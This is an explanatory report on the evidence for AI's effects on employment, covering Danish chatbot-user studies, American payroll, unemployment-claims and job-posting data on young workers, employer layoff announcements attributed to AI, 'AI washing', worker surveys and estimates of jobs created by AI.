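Programmers are a small part of the workforce, so even a steep fall in their numbers would barely change total employment. Economists have looked for wider effects of AI in payrolls, tax records, unemployment claims and job advertisements covering hundreds of occupations, and have found little change in overall employment or pay. But American payroll records show a growing shortfall of young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, and economists disagree about how much of it AI caused.

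### Chatbot users in Denmark

Most of these studies compare occupations by their exposure to AI, without knowing which workers or employers use it. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), first circulated as *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, instead uses difference-in-differences to compare chatbot users with similar non-users before and after chatbots arrived. In late 2024, Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces, all in 11 highly exposed occupations such as journalism, marketing, customer support and software development. They linked the answers to official monthly records of pay and hours.

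By December 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release, using a chatbot had made almost no difference to earnings, hours or hourly wages. The margins of error exclude average effects larger than 2 per cent, or 800 kroner for someone paid 40,000 kroner a month. The paper's first version gave a tighter limit, and del Rio-Chanona and colleagues cite its effects as smaller than 1 per cent. The result was the same for people who used chatbots every day, and none of the 11 occupations showed a significant effect. Workplaces that encouraged chatbot use hired and lost staff at the same rates as other workplaces, even among early-career workers.

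Low use cannot explain these results. In workplaces that encouraged chatbots, supplied their own and trained people to use them, 93 per cent of workers had used one for work and 19 per cent reported saving more than an hour a day. Eighty-five per cent of users spent the time they saved on other tasks in the same job. Chatbot users were more likely to change occupation, and the earnings of those who did grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers'. These people were too few to raise average earnings, and ambitious people may be more likely both to try chatbots and to change jobs.

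This method misses any loss that users and non-users share. If clients start writing their own marketing copy with ChatGPT, an agency loses orders whether or not its staff use chatbots, and the comparison shows no effect. Employers might also stop hiring before they adopt AI because they expect it to be useful soon. The records end before coding agents such as Claude Code came into use. The study is therefore strong evidence that the chatbots of 2023 and 2024 did not quickly change the pay or hours of the people who used them, but much weaker evidence about the effects of AI in 2026.

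### Occupations, layoffs and vacancies in the United States

The Budget Lab at Yale University looked for disruption in the American occupational mix, meaning the share of workers in each occupation. It uses a dissimilarity index, which gives the share of workers who would have to change occupation to restore an earlier mix. If a country with 50 clerks, 30 nurses and 20 drivers in every 100 workers later has 46, 33 and 21, the index is

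(4 + 3 + 1) / 2 = 4

or 4 per cent. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse*, by the researchers themselves, reports that in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release the mix changed only slightly faster than it had after the arrival of computers and the internet. The faster change had also begun before ChatGPT. The share of workers in highly exposed jobs stayed about the same, and unemployed people were no more likely than before to come from such jobs.

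Nolan (2025), in *The AI jobs apocalypse is not yet upon us*, reports that the researchers found slightly larger changes among recent graduates but warned that the sample was small. According to Fortune, an update in early 2026 again found "stability, not major disruption" across the economy and called anxiety about AI's current effects largely speculative.

The researchers say their approach would detect a large disruption but might miss a small one. The index would also stay at zero if every occupation shrank by the same proportion. Unemployment rates help rule that out, and they also show no special harm to exposed workers. SIEPR calculates that between 2022 and 2026 unemployment rose by 0.77 percentage points in the most exposed fifth of occupations and by 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth.

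Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026) studied layoffs in *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California*. Californians who claim unemployment insurance choose their last occupation from a list, so the researchers could sort claims by exposure to AI. Highly exposed occupations accounted for 30.3 per cent of claims from 2023 to 2025, compared with 27.8 per cent from 2017 to 2019, a difference that was not statistically significant. As of October 2026, California Policy Lab's *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (2026) still showed no surge, with about 49,800 claims a month from these occupations, slightly fewer than the month before.

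Some groups did worse. Among people with a bachelor's degree who had worked in highly exposed occupations, monthly claims rose from about 13,000 in November 2022 to more than 22,000 in July 2023, and were still about 16,000 in May 2026. Claims from exposed occupations also rose by more than half in the San Francisco Bay Area. The 2023 peak came soon after the large technology layoffs, which ChatGPT cannot have caused. Hyman and colleagues think pandemic-era hiring is a less convincing explanation for the claims of 2025 and 2026. However, many laid-off people find work before they file a claim. When companies hire less, fewer find work in time, so claims can rise even if layoffs don't.

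The researchers checked whether the claims data would reveal layoffs linked to AI by looking at six large employers that had announced such layoffs. About 58 per cent of the affected staff filed a claim within ten weeks, so a big wave of similar layoffs would probably have shown up in the data. But the data omit freelancers, people who were never hired and many young workers, who often have not worked long enough to qualify.

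Vacancies in occupations exposed to AI have fallen, but it is unclear whether AI is the cause. *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026), by Richard Audoly and two colleagues at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, compares American job advertisements in more and less exposed occupations. Advertisements for the more exposed occupations fell relative to the rest, but the decline began before 2022, did not clearly speed up after ChatGPT's release and levelled off after 2023. Within exposed occupations, advertisements for junior and senior staff moved roughly in parallel.

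### Young workers in exposed occupations

The strongest evidence of harm comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). It uses records from ADP, a company that handles payroll for firms with more than 26 million American workers. The main sample covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month, at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. The paper divides occupations into five groups by AI exposure, using the scores from *GPTs are GPTs*.

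Between November 2022 and June 2026, total employment at these firms rose by about 6 per cent, and by about 4 per cent in the most exposed group of occupations. Workers aged 22 to 25 had a very different experience. Their employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. Compared with what it would have been if it had kept pace, employment in the exposed occupations was short by

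1 − 0.89/1.10 = 0.19

or 19 per cent. More than half of this gap comes from the fall in exposed occupations and the rest from growth elsewhere, so it would be wrong to say that a fifth of the exposed jobs disappeared. Older workers in exposed occupations had no comparable shortfall.

The study's well-known estimate of 13 per cent comes from its first version, in August 2025, and a revision that November gave 16 per cent. Both estimates used a different method from the one that gives 19 per cent for June 2026. By the method used for June 2026, the gap was 15 per cent in July 2025, so it widened by four percentage points in about a year.

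Youth employment fell mainly in occupations where people mostly used Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, to do tasks for them, and was flat or rising where they mostly used it to help with their own work. Employment growth among workers aged 22 to 25 was about 10 percentage points lower for each standard deviation higher an occupation scored on automation. The relationship weakened steadily with age. This pattern is better evidence of AI's involvement than the 19 per cent gap, because a general slump in office hiring would not obviously vary with how people use Claude.

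Since ChatGPT's release, base pay has changed at a similar rate in occupations more and less exposed to AI. But the payroll data leave out bonuses, overtime and shares, which employers can cut more easily than salaries.

Other researchers have found that fewer people are entering junior jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite Lee Tucker of the US Census Bureau, who used government employment records, and Seyed Mahdi Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger, who used résumés and job advertisements. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger inferred that a firm had adopted AI if it advertised for people with generative AI skills. Humlum and Vestergaard doubt that this method detects ordinary use, since a firm can give all its staff a chatbot without advertising for an AI specialist.

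Early-career employment in exposed occupations has fallen in Denmark too, but Humlum and Vestergaard found that firms using chatbots were not responsible for the decline. This is the most direct evidence against blaming AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not repeat the test because ADP's data do not identify firms. They compared states instead, and found that employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations fell most, by about 19 per cent, where people used Claude most. But the decline was also steeper in the West (21 per cent) than in the South (7 per cent), so the result may partly reflect where technology companies are.

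### How a hiring slowdown reduces youth employment without layoffs

A company can end up with far fewer young workers without dismissing anyone, because its young workers get older. Suppose a firm has 40 workers aged 22 to 25, ten of each age, and 160 older ones. Each year it hires ten 22-year-olds, ten workers turn 26 and ten older workers retire. Then it cuts hiring to six a year.

| Years after the cut | Hired that year | Workers aged 22 to 25 | Workers aged 26 and over | Layoffs |
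|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 40 | 160 | 0 |
| 1 | 6 | 36 | 160 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 32 | 160 | 0 |
| 3 | 6 | 28 | 160 | 0 |
| 4 | 6 | 24 | 160 | 0 |

After four years the firm has 40 per cent fewer young workers but only 8 per cent fewer workers overall. Nobody has filed an unemployment claim, because the people who lost out were never hired.

The ADP records broadly fit this example. Since 2022, the rate at which young people leave or lose their jobs has fallen at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed, while a gap has opened between the two groups' hiring rates. The fall in separations among young workers is compatible with rising claims among Californian graduates, because the claims come mostly from older people and from a state with an unusually large technology industry.

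Older workers may be safe only because they already have jobs, so their stable employment in the ADP data is weak evidence that AI spares people with experience. A general hiring slowdown could produce the same age pattern. It could do more harm in exposed occupations because many of them require a degree, so people enter them at 22 or later. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that they found a similar gap in jobs that do not require a degree and among workers aged 18 to 21.

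### Why the studies disagree

Much of the apparent conflict is a matter of scale. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, and about 57 per cent of them were in the two most exposed groups of occupations in 2022. Even if the whole 21-point difference in growth represents lost jobs, it comes to at most

0.10 × 0.57 × 0.21 = 0.012

or 1.2 per cent of employment, spread over three and a half years. An index of the whole occupational mix could easily miss that.

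The ADP sample may also exaggerate the national decline. In ADP's data, employment growth for workers aged 22 to 25 between 2022 and 2024 was 13.2 percentage points lower in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey of households, the difference was only 2.2 points and could have been zero. The two sources show similar gaps in professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points. They differ in education, health and public administration, where the most exposed occupations did much better in the government survey. ADP's sample leans towards large firms, so some young people may have found similar work at employers outside it. In 2024 the Census Bureau also changed how it weights the survey, which may account for part of the discrepancy.

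Results also depend on which other causes researchers allow for. The table shows how much less youth employment grew in the most exposed group of occupations than in the least exposed, from November 2022 to June 2026. Brynjolfsson and colleagues made each estimate twice, once using firms in the data since 2018 and once using firms in the data since 2021.

| What the estimate allows for | Firms since 2018 | Firms since 2021 |
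|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | −17.9 points | −19.3 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −17.4 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | −18.5 |
| Share of graduates in the occupation | −9.1 | −5.9 |
| All three | −8.0 | −5.1 |

With all three controls, neither estimate is statistically distinguishable from zero. Controlling for education accounts for most of the reduction. If young graduates are struggling for reasons other than AI, such as poor schooling during the pandemic, the smaller estimates are closer to AI's effect. But if AI is best at what people learn at university, controlling for education removes part of that effect. The data can hardly distinguish between these possibilities, because graduates make up at most 35 per cent of workers in each of the least exposed occupations.

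Interest rates seem to matter little in the table, but the test is imperfect because it relies on how occupations responded to rate changes before 2020. Those changes mostly affected industries that make goods, such as construction, which is very sensitive to interest rates and has little exposure to AI. The 2022 rate rises may have affected office jobs in other ways, such as by making start-ups more expensive to finance.

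Researchers also disagree about the role of remote work. Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements, and found that remote work accounted for much of the link between AI exposure and weak junior hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed their method as closely as they could with ADP payroll data and still found a link with AI. The choice of data may explain the difference.

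The headline estimates of 2025 also controlled for anything that affected a whole firm in a given month. Suppose a bank cuts all its staff by 10 per cent while a hospital adds 10 per cent. If most of the bank's young workers are in exposed jobs and most of the hospital's are not, a simple comparison would wrongly attribute the difference to AI. Comparing exposed and less exposed workers within the same firm avoids this mistake, but it also hides AI's effect if the bank cut all its hiring because of AI. In the 2026 version, these estimates still point to a decline for young workers, but their precision varies, and they were more sensitive than the simple comparison to changes in how the team processed the data.

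The choice of exposure score can greatly affect results for job advertisements, as it did for Hartley and colleagues, but it matters less for the result on young workers. Their employment in the most exposed occupations still fell by 10 to 13 per cent with five alternative scores.

The hardest disagreement is about timing. Among young workers, exposed occupations had gained about 13 percentage points on the least exposed ones by mid-2020, but they lost that advantage by November 2022 and then lost about 17 points more. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that a return to normal after the pandemic would have stopped in 2022, and that the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked.

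This argument is weaker than it seems, because youth employment in the example above falls for four years after a single cut in hiring. A hiring slump that began in 2022 could therefore have kept reducing the number of young workers even after its cause had gone. That would also explain why the employment gap kept growing after 2023 while the vacancy gap did not. But real workers change jobs, which speeds up the adjustment, so most of the effect should have appeared within the first two or three years. The further widening of the employment gap between 2025 and 2026 is harder to explain without a new fall in hiring.

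SIEPR notes that when Brynjolfsson and colleagues added more controls in the 2025 version, a notable decline appeared only in 2024. By then more employers were using AI and the models were much better. AI is therefore a poor explanation for the first fall in junior hiring but a plausible contributor to the later one.

### The American labour market in late 2026

American employers are dismissing very few people. Lichtenberg reports that new unemployment claims averaged 195,000 a week in the four weeks to 7 November 2026, which Goldman Sachs called the lowest in the series' history. In mid-July, weekly claims fell to 189,000, the fewest since 1969, when the country had about half as many workers.

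Finding a job is harder. Employers hired 5.4 million people in September, equal to 3.4 per cent of total employment. According to SIEPR, unemployment among recent graduates reached 5.6 per cent in early 2026, 1.6 percentage points higher than three years before. The labour market can therefore look poor to people seeking their first job even when it looks secure to those already employed.

The United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had if the growth of 2005 to 2019 had continued, according to a November estimate by the Burning Glass Institute, a research organisation, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by the former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, report about 31.9 million white-collar jobs against an expected 33.4 million, a shortfall of 4.5 per cent. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since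 April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

The 1.5 million "missing" jobs were not necessarily lost to AI. More than half would have existed only if the old growth had continued, and anything that slowed growth would have widened the gap. The researchers mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom. Slower growth in the working-age population could have the same effect. The fall of 700,000 is a firmer figure because it doesn't depend on a trend, though it starts from a time when many companies still employed people they had hired during the boom.

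The fall may be consistent with the ADP data, in which employment grew even in the most exposed occupations. ADP's main sample contains only firms that stayed in it from 2021 to 2026, and firms that survive tend to grow faster than average. White-collar jobs and AI-exposed jobs also overlap only partly.

The report by Burning Glass and RAISE US also found that in industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job advertisements in the year to June 2026 was 3 to 8 per cent below its average since 2021. The share hardly changed in the economy as a whole. If entry-level jobs normally made up 20 per cent of advertisements, this would be a fall to between 18.4 and 19.4 per cent, which is too small to explain much of the difficulty young people have had. The New York Fed team found no such shift towards senior staff, but its data ended earlier and it compared occupations rather than industries.

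### Why the overall effects have been small

Slow adoption is the simplest explanation. In the US Census Bureau's survey, about 20 per cent of firms use AI. Ramp, a company that manages business spending, finds that more than half of its clients pay for AI, but its clients are disproportionately technology firms. Even firms that have adopted AI mostly use it for one or two functions, or only occasionally. Brookings attributes the uneven spread to concerns about privacy, security and legal liability, which are strongest in law, finance and medicine.

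Pay and employment hardly changed in the Danish results even where nearly everyone had tried a chatbot, so slow adoption is probably only part of the reason for the lack of change. How firms use AI may matter more than how many use it. About half of the conversations people had with Claude in a chat window helped them with their own work, but when businesses built Claude into their own software, 77 per cent of the use was for automation. If more employers reorganise work around this kind of automation, the Danish results will be a poor guide to AI's effect on pay and employment.

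Another explanation is that most jobs are bundles of tasks. Liberty Street Economics points out that a single task can limit how far employers can automate an occupation, even if AI can do many of the others. Suppose each of eight clerks saves one hour in an eight-hour day. The company now has only enough work for seven clerks. But if each works for a different department, the company still needs all eight, and they will probably fill the hour with something else, as most Danish chatbot users did. When one leaves, however, the other seven may be able to share the work, and the company may not hire a replacement. This could explain why layoffs have stayed low while hiring has weakened.

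The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan compares work to a sandwich in which the meat shrinks while the bun grows, as AI does more of the core task and people spend more time checking and supervising it. Richard Hanania says companies also keep staff because managers like to have people to boss around and do not want to feel guilty about cutting jobs. These motives might delay layoffs for a long time in a profitable company but would protect jobs less in one that was losing money.

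Rising demand could also offset displacement, as it apparently has for software developers. SIEPR cites research that found employment at Ramp's clients grew by 10 per cent in the two years after they adopted AI, mostly at the firms that spent the most on it per employee. But firms that expect to grow are also more likely to buy new software. In Denmark, workplaces that encouraged chatbots did not grow faster than others, so demand does not yet convincingly explain the pattern across the workforce as a whole.

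AI may not have changed most employers' need for workers. In the Census Bureau's survey, only 5 per cent of firms reported any effect on employment, split evenly between gains and losses. Four in five executives surveyed by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta said AI had not yet changed their headcount or productivity.

Goldman Sachs's economists expect larger job losses in the next recession. Their history of routine jobs supports this, but if AI is partly causing the weak hiring of young people, some of the adjustment has already begun without a recession. Goldman does not forecast a recession for 2027 and expects the economy to grow by 2.4 per cent, so its theory may go untested for some time. Weak hiring would make any recession worse for people who lost their jobs, whether or not AI had caused the layoffs, because they would be competing for fewer openings from the start.

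## Layoffs and job losses attributed to AI

Payroll records can show that an occupation is shrinking, but not why an employer dismissed a particular person, so researchers and reporters mostly rely on employers or workers who attribute a job loss to AI. Employers know their own reasons but may not give them honestly. They may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, or leave AI's role unmentioned to avoid criticism. Workers have less reason to mislead, but few know why they lost their jobs.

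### The Challenger count

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a Chicago company that helps dismissed workers find new jobs, counts the job cuts that US-based employers announce each month and sorts them by the reason each employer gave. It first listed AI as a reason in May 2023, when employers attributed 3,900 cuts to it, or about 4.9 per cent of that month's total, according to Fox Business' *AI cost nearly 4,000 people in the U.S. their jobs, report says*. All 3,900 were in the technology sector, according to a CNN story collected in Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *May 2023 Layoffs Jump on Tech, Retail, Auto* (2023).

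Employers attributed 214,218 job cuts to AI from 2023 through November 2026, according to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026). Two-thirds of those cuts came in 2026, 54,836 in 2025, and only about 17,000 in 2023 and 2024 together. The table combines these reports with monthly figures for the spring from Founder Reports' *AI Layoffs by Company* (2026).

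| Period | Cuts attributed to AI | Share of all announced cuts |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 3,900 | 5% |
| January to November 2025 | 54,694 | 5% |
| March 2026 | 15,341 | 25% |
| April 2026 | 21,490 | 26% |
| May 2026 | 38,579 | 40% |
| June 2026 | 14,029 | 31% |
| October 2026 | 1,265 | 3% |
| November 2026 | 20,992 | 28% |
| January to November 2026 | 142,393 | 21% |

AI's share of announced job cuts rose partly because employers announced fewer cuts for other reasons. Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, counts 692,510 cuts in the first eleven months of 2026, down from 1,170,821 a year earlier. More than half of that decline was in government. If the total had stayed at its 2025 level, the same number of AI cuts would have been 12 per cent of the total instead of 21 per cent.

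The monthly figures also vary too much to track the spread of a technology. Job cuts attributed to AI rose more than sixteenfold between October and November 2026, and a single company may account for most of the rise. Ohio-based Procter & Gamble said in November that it would reduce its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 per cent by 2030, and named AI among its reasons. Employers in Ohio announced 15,790 cuts that month, up from 1,380 a year earlier. If most of those were Procter & Gamble's, November's figure consists largely of jobs that will disappear gradually over four years, or perhaps not at all if the company changes its plans.

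The count also covers only a small fraction of layoffs. American employers shed about 1.7 million workers in a typical month, according to The Economist's *The jobs apocalypse is postponed. An AI jobs boom is here*, so the cuts in Challenger's total for 2026 amount to less than 4 per cent of layoffs over the same period. The rest mostly happen without a public announcement, often at small firms. The cuts that employers attributed to AI made up a fifth of Challenger's total but were equivalent to only about 0.8 per cent of all American layoffs, and nobody knows how often AI played a part in the others.

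### Why employers exaggerate or stay silent

The Daily Upside reports that in a survey of 1,000 American hiring managers by the job site Resume.org, 59 per cent said they emphasise AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it "plays better with stakeholders" than financial problems do. People call this "AI washing". OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, agrees that some companies do it, though he has an interest in playing down the harm his products cause.

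Investors do not reliably reward such announcements. A Financial Times analysis republished by The Irish Times (2026) found that fewer than half of the AI-related job cuts announced in the past year had lifted the company's share price the next day. Over the following 30 trading days, the companies' shares did almost 10 per cent worse than the Nasdaq. Many were software firms whose shares had already fallen in a sell-off, so the announcements may not have caused the poor performance. Ma (2026), in *90% of executives say AI hasn’t boosted productivity*, also found an average share-price reaction close to zero. Executives may still hope for a rise like that of the payments company Block, whose shares jumped when it announced that it would cut 4,000 jobs because of AI.

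Layoffs caused by AI are hard to count when employers don't disclose the cause. When Challenger published its first AI figure, it warned that companies were usually reticent about such layoffs and that the true number could be higher, according to DailyAI's *AI directly linked to 3,900 lay-offs in May, according to report* (2023). The title of Bloomberg Government's *Companies Are Warming Up to Saying AI Is the Reason* (2025) suggests that companies have since become more willing to name AI. This change alone could produce a steep rise in the count. If AI eliminated 100,000 jobs every year, and employers admitted it for one job in twenty at first but for one in two a few years later, the annual count would rise from 5,000 to 50,000 with no change in actual losses.

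It is therefore hard to say whether Challenger's count is too high or too low. The research firm Forrester estimated that AI and automation eliminated fewer than 100,000 American jobs in 2025. That estimate is consistent with Challenger's figure of 54,836, but also with a much smaller one.

Even honest layoff announcements would miss much of AI's effect on employment. The Foundation for American Innovation's *AI Layoff Announcements Are a Poor Proxy for AI's Impact on Jobs* (2026) points out that they leave out people a company never hired and jobs that AI creates. They also miss layoffs that AI causes at a company's rivals. If one insurer uses AI to lower its prices and takes customers from another, the second may lay off staff and truthfully blame falling sales.

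### What companies mean by an AI layoff

Employers use "because of AI" for quite different decisions. The Irish Times, Bloomberg Government and Human Resources Director describe the following examples.

| Employer | Date | Announced cuts | Connection with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salesforce | September 2025 | 4,000 customer support jobs | AI was at least part of the reason |
| Lufthansa | September 2025 | 4,000 administrative jobs by the end of the decade | Greater use of AI was one of several reasons |
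| Meta | January 2026 | 1,000 jobs in its metaverse division | The company was moving money to AI devices |
| Block | February 2026 | 4,000 jobs, nearly half the workforce | A smaller team could do more with AI tools |
| Atlassian | March 2026 | 1,600 jobs | The savings would help pay for investment in AI |
| Procter & Gamble | November 2026 | 20 to 30 per cent of product-supply staff by 2030 | AI was one of several reasons |

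Block and probably Salesforce were describing displacement, whereas Meta and Atlassian wanted to spend the money on something else, and some of the work their laid-off employees did may have stopped. Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm that keeps the count, told CBS News that whether or not AI is replacing individual jobs, it is taking "the money for those roles".

Layoffs made to pay for AI should become rarer when companies stop increasing their spending on it, even if the software keeps improving, while layoffs made because software does the work could continue after the investment boom ends.

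Customer support is the most credible case of displacement. Many companies employ large numbers of people to answer similar questions and can count how many the software resolves by itself. Kate Leggett, an analyst at Forrester, says she increasingly sees boards order managers to automate this work. But Carl-Benedikt Frey, who helped produce the 47 per cent estimate of 2013, has seen no compelling evidence that the companies announcing AI layoffs are automating much work, and thinks many of them want to impress investors.

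Plans that run for several years are especially hard to judge. In June 2023 DailyAI mentioned that the British telecoms company BT was expected to replace more than 10,000 employees with AI, over twice Challenger's figure for the previous month, which covered only US-based employers. A forecast of this size can frighten people immediately, but the company can make the cuts slowly, partly by not replacing staff who leave, which makes it hard to tell which jobs were lost to AI.

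### Whether the companies had adopted AI

If AI had replaced the workers, companies should have been using it before the cuts. Ma, who teaches business administration at the University of Pittsburgh, studied hundreds of announcements of AI investments and layoffs by American public companies over five years. The two kinds of announcement became more frequent together. He interprets this as a deliberate strategy by managers of investing in AI and then cutting staff to show a quick return. But the same pattern would have appeared if companies had merely begun to mention AI in everything they announced.

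More importantly, Ma found that some companies laid people off before investing in AI, to free up money for it, so AI cannot already have been doing those people's work.

In a survey of more than 1,000 executives, described in Built In's *Did AI Really Take Your Job, or Is it ‘AI Washing’?*, 60 per cent said they had reduced their workforce in anticipation of what AI would do, and 29 per cent had hired fewer people than normal. Only 2 per cent had made large staff reductions because of AI they had already put into use. Part of the gap arises because the 60 per cent includes small reductions and the 2 per cent does not. Still, the survey is strong evidence that many employers cut jobs on the basis of a forecast. They may have to hire again if the software doesn't improve as they expect.

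Companies that use AI have mostly been growing. Revelio Labs' *Ben Zweig on CNBC* reports that since October 2022 their headcount has grown by 27 per cent relative to companies that do not use it. Senior positions grew by 31 per cent and junior ones by 6 per cent. AI may not have caused this growth, since successful firms can better afford to experiment. But the figures suggest that a typical company using AI has not been shrinking its workforce, and that the weakness is in junior hiring, which does not appear in layoff announcements.

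Lisa Simon, Revelio's chief economist, draws much the same distinction. She does not find the large layoff announcements very credible, but thinks AI has helped companies get away with hiring less than usual. SIEPR reports that human resources executives also say AI's effects are easier to see in merged roles and avoided hiring. Fortune (2025) reports that executives on earnings calls in the third quarter of 2025 attributed only about 15 per cent of the layoffs they discussed to AI, but that companies that talked about AI in connection with their workforce were cutting back disproportionately on hiring.

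### What workers report

Workers' answers depend heavily on whether a pollster asks what they know or what they suspect. In Gallup's February 2026 survey, only 1 per cent of laid-off workers gave AI or automation as the main reason for losing their job (Revell, *Workers who don't use AI more likely to be laid off*, 2026). Fifteen per cent named restructuring, and 11 per cent each named cost-cutting and economic conditions (SmarterArticles, *AI and the Jobs Never Posted*, 2026). AI could have caused some of those layoffs too, since an employer that merges two teams because software has halved their work would probably tell staff it was restructuring.

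Five months later the careers website ResumeGenius asked 1,000 laid-off Americans whether AI or automation had *contributed* to their job loss, and 53 per cent thought it had. Only 22 per cent said their employer had confirmed it, so the other 31 per cent were guessing. O'Bannon (2026) emphasises in *53% of Laid-Off Workers Believe AI Played a Role* that most were never told. The respondents came from an opt-in panel, so 53 per cent is a poor estimate for laid-off workers in general.

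A worker and an employer can attribute the same layoff to AI for different reasons. Lindsay, a strategist at the software company Oracle for more than a decade, lost her job in 2026. She was one of 21,000 people whose dismissal Oracle linked to increased investment in AI. She told the Financial Times that the company had pressed staff to use AI and that they were training something that would "ultimately replace us". She may be right, but a company can cut jobs to pay for AI even if it has no software that can do them.

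The sociologist Jeff Dixon asked about job gains as well as losses. Between 30 July and 4 August 2026, the polling company YouGov put his questions to 1,250 employed American adults. Dixon, in *How Many Jobs Might AI Replace?*, reports that since 2023:

- about 3 per cent had lost a job due to AI
- about 6 per cent had found a job that did not exist before AI, such as labelling data
- about 9 per cent had received a promotion or advancement that they believed was related to AI

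Another 3 to 4 per cent were unsure in each case. Dixon, who calls himself an AI pessimist, was surprised that so few people had lost a job.

The study's main flaw is that YouGov surveyed only people in work. It could count people who had lost a job to AI and found another, but it missed those who were still looking. This biases the results towards job gains, since most people who had found a new AI job would still have been employed. The effect is probably small, because unemployment was only 4.1 per cent. Even if a quarter of the unemployed had lost their jobs to AI, including them would have raised the share reporting such a loss from 3 to about 4 per cent. Including people who had stopped looking for work would raise it further, and the American workforce was shrinking at the time.

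Mistaken answers could matter more, because the 3 per cent who said they had lost a job to AI were only about 38 of the 1,250 people surveyed. Suppose that 1 per cent had lost a job to AI, and that 2 per cent of the others said they had because they misread the question or wrongly blamed AI. The survey would have found about 3 per cent, and about two-thirds of those answers would have been wrong. The same problem affects the 6 per cent who reported a new kind of job.

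SmarterArticles calculates that 3 per cent of employed Americans is about 4.9 million people. That is roughly 23 times the number of job cuts that employers have attributed to AI since 2023. Unannounced layoffs at small firms could explain some of the difference, as could freelancers who count a lost client as a lost job. But a gap this large suggests that at least one of the figures, and probably both, is a very inaccurate measure of displacement.

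### The Economist's estimate of a million new jobs

In September 2026 The Economist estimated that AI had created about one million jobs in the United States, compared with roughly 200,000 layoffs attributed to it since mid-2023. The estimate appears to rest mainly on two calculations:

1. In five industries involved in building data centres, from electrical contracting to equipment manufacturing, employment had grown by about 320,000 more since 2023 than broader trends in construction and manufacturing would suggest.
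2. In the professions closest to AI, such as engineering, software development and data science, employment had grown by about 730,000 more since 2022 than it would have at the rate of professional employment overall.

Together these come to 1.05 million jobs. The Economist acknowledges that AI did not create all of them, since factories and electricity grids also needed builders. Some of the new workers must have come from other employers. Electrical firms were so short of staff that the head of a transformer factory asked a visiting economist to run a production line.

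The second calculation depends on the choice of comparison, so the same occupation can appear as evidence that AI creates jobs or that it reduces them. Software developers count as a gain here because their numbers grew faster than those of other professionals. But Crane and Soto compared the growth in coders' numbers with its past rate and with the industries that employ them, and found an unexplained slowdown after ChatGPT's release.

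Other estimates of new jobs are similar. LinkedIn counts about 640,000 new AI-specific jobs between 2023 and 2025. Gad Levanon of the Burning Glass Institute puts "AI jobs" at roughly 1 per cent of professional jobs, or on the order of a million. Levanon's two figures can both be right only if the United States has about 100 million professional jobs, or three-fifths of all workers, so the million is probably too high or the 1 per cent too low.

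Because researchers obtained the figures in such different ways, subtracting one from another does not give AI's net effect on jobs.

| Figure | What it measures | Who decided that AI was the cause | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger: 214,218 cuts since 2023 | Cuts that employers announced, including plans | Employers | Unannounced cuts and people never hired |
| Dixon: 3 per cent lost a job | Employed people who lost a job since 2023 | Workers | Anyone still out of work |
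| Dixon: 6 per cent found a new kind of job | People who moved into such a job, whether or not it raised total employment | Workers | Extra jobs in older occupations, such as electricians |
| The Economist: about 1 million jobs created | Growth above trend in selected industries and professions | The Economist, from the trend | Growth below trend in other occupations |

The Economist's comparison is lopsided because it credits AI with nearly all above-trend growth but counts only the losses that employers admitted were due to AI. The same article reports that since January 2023 employment has fallen by about 10 per cent in customer service and by about 15 per cent among secretaries and administrative assistants. The United States had nearly 3 million customer service representatives in 2018. If the number was similar in early 2023, that occupation alone has lost about 300,000 jobs, more than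 all the layoffs in the comparison. AI may have caused only part of that fall, but the same is true of the growth among engineers and electricians.
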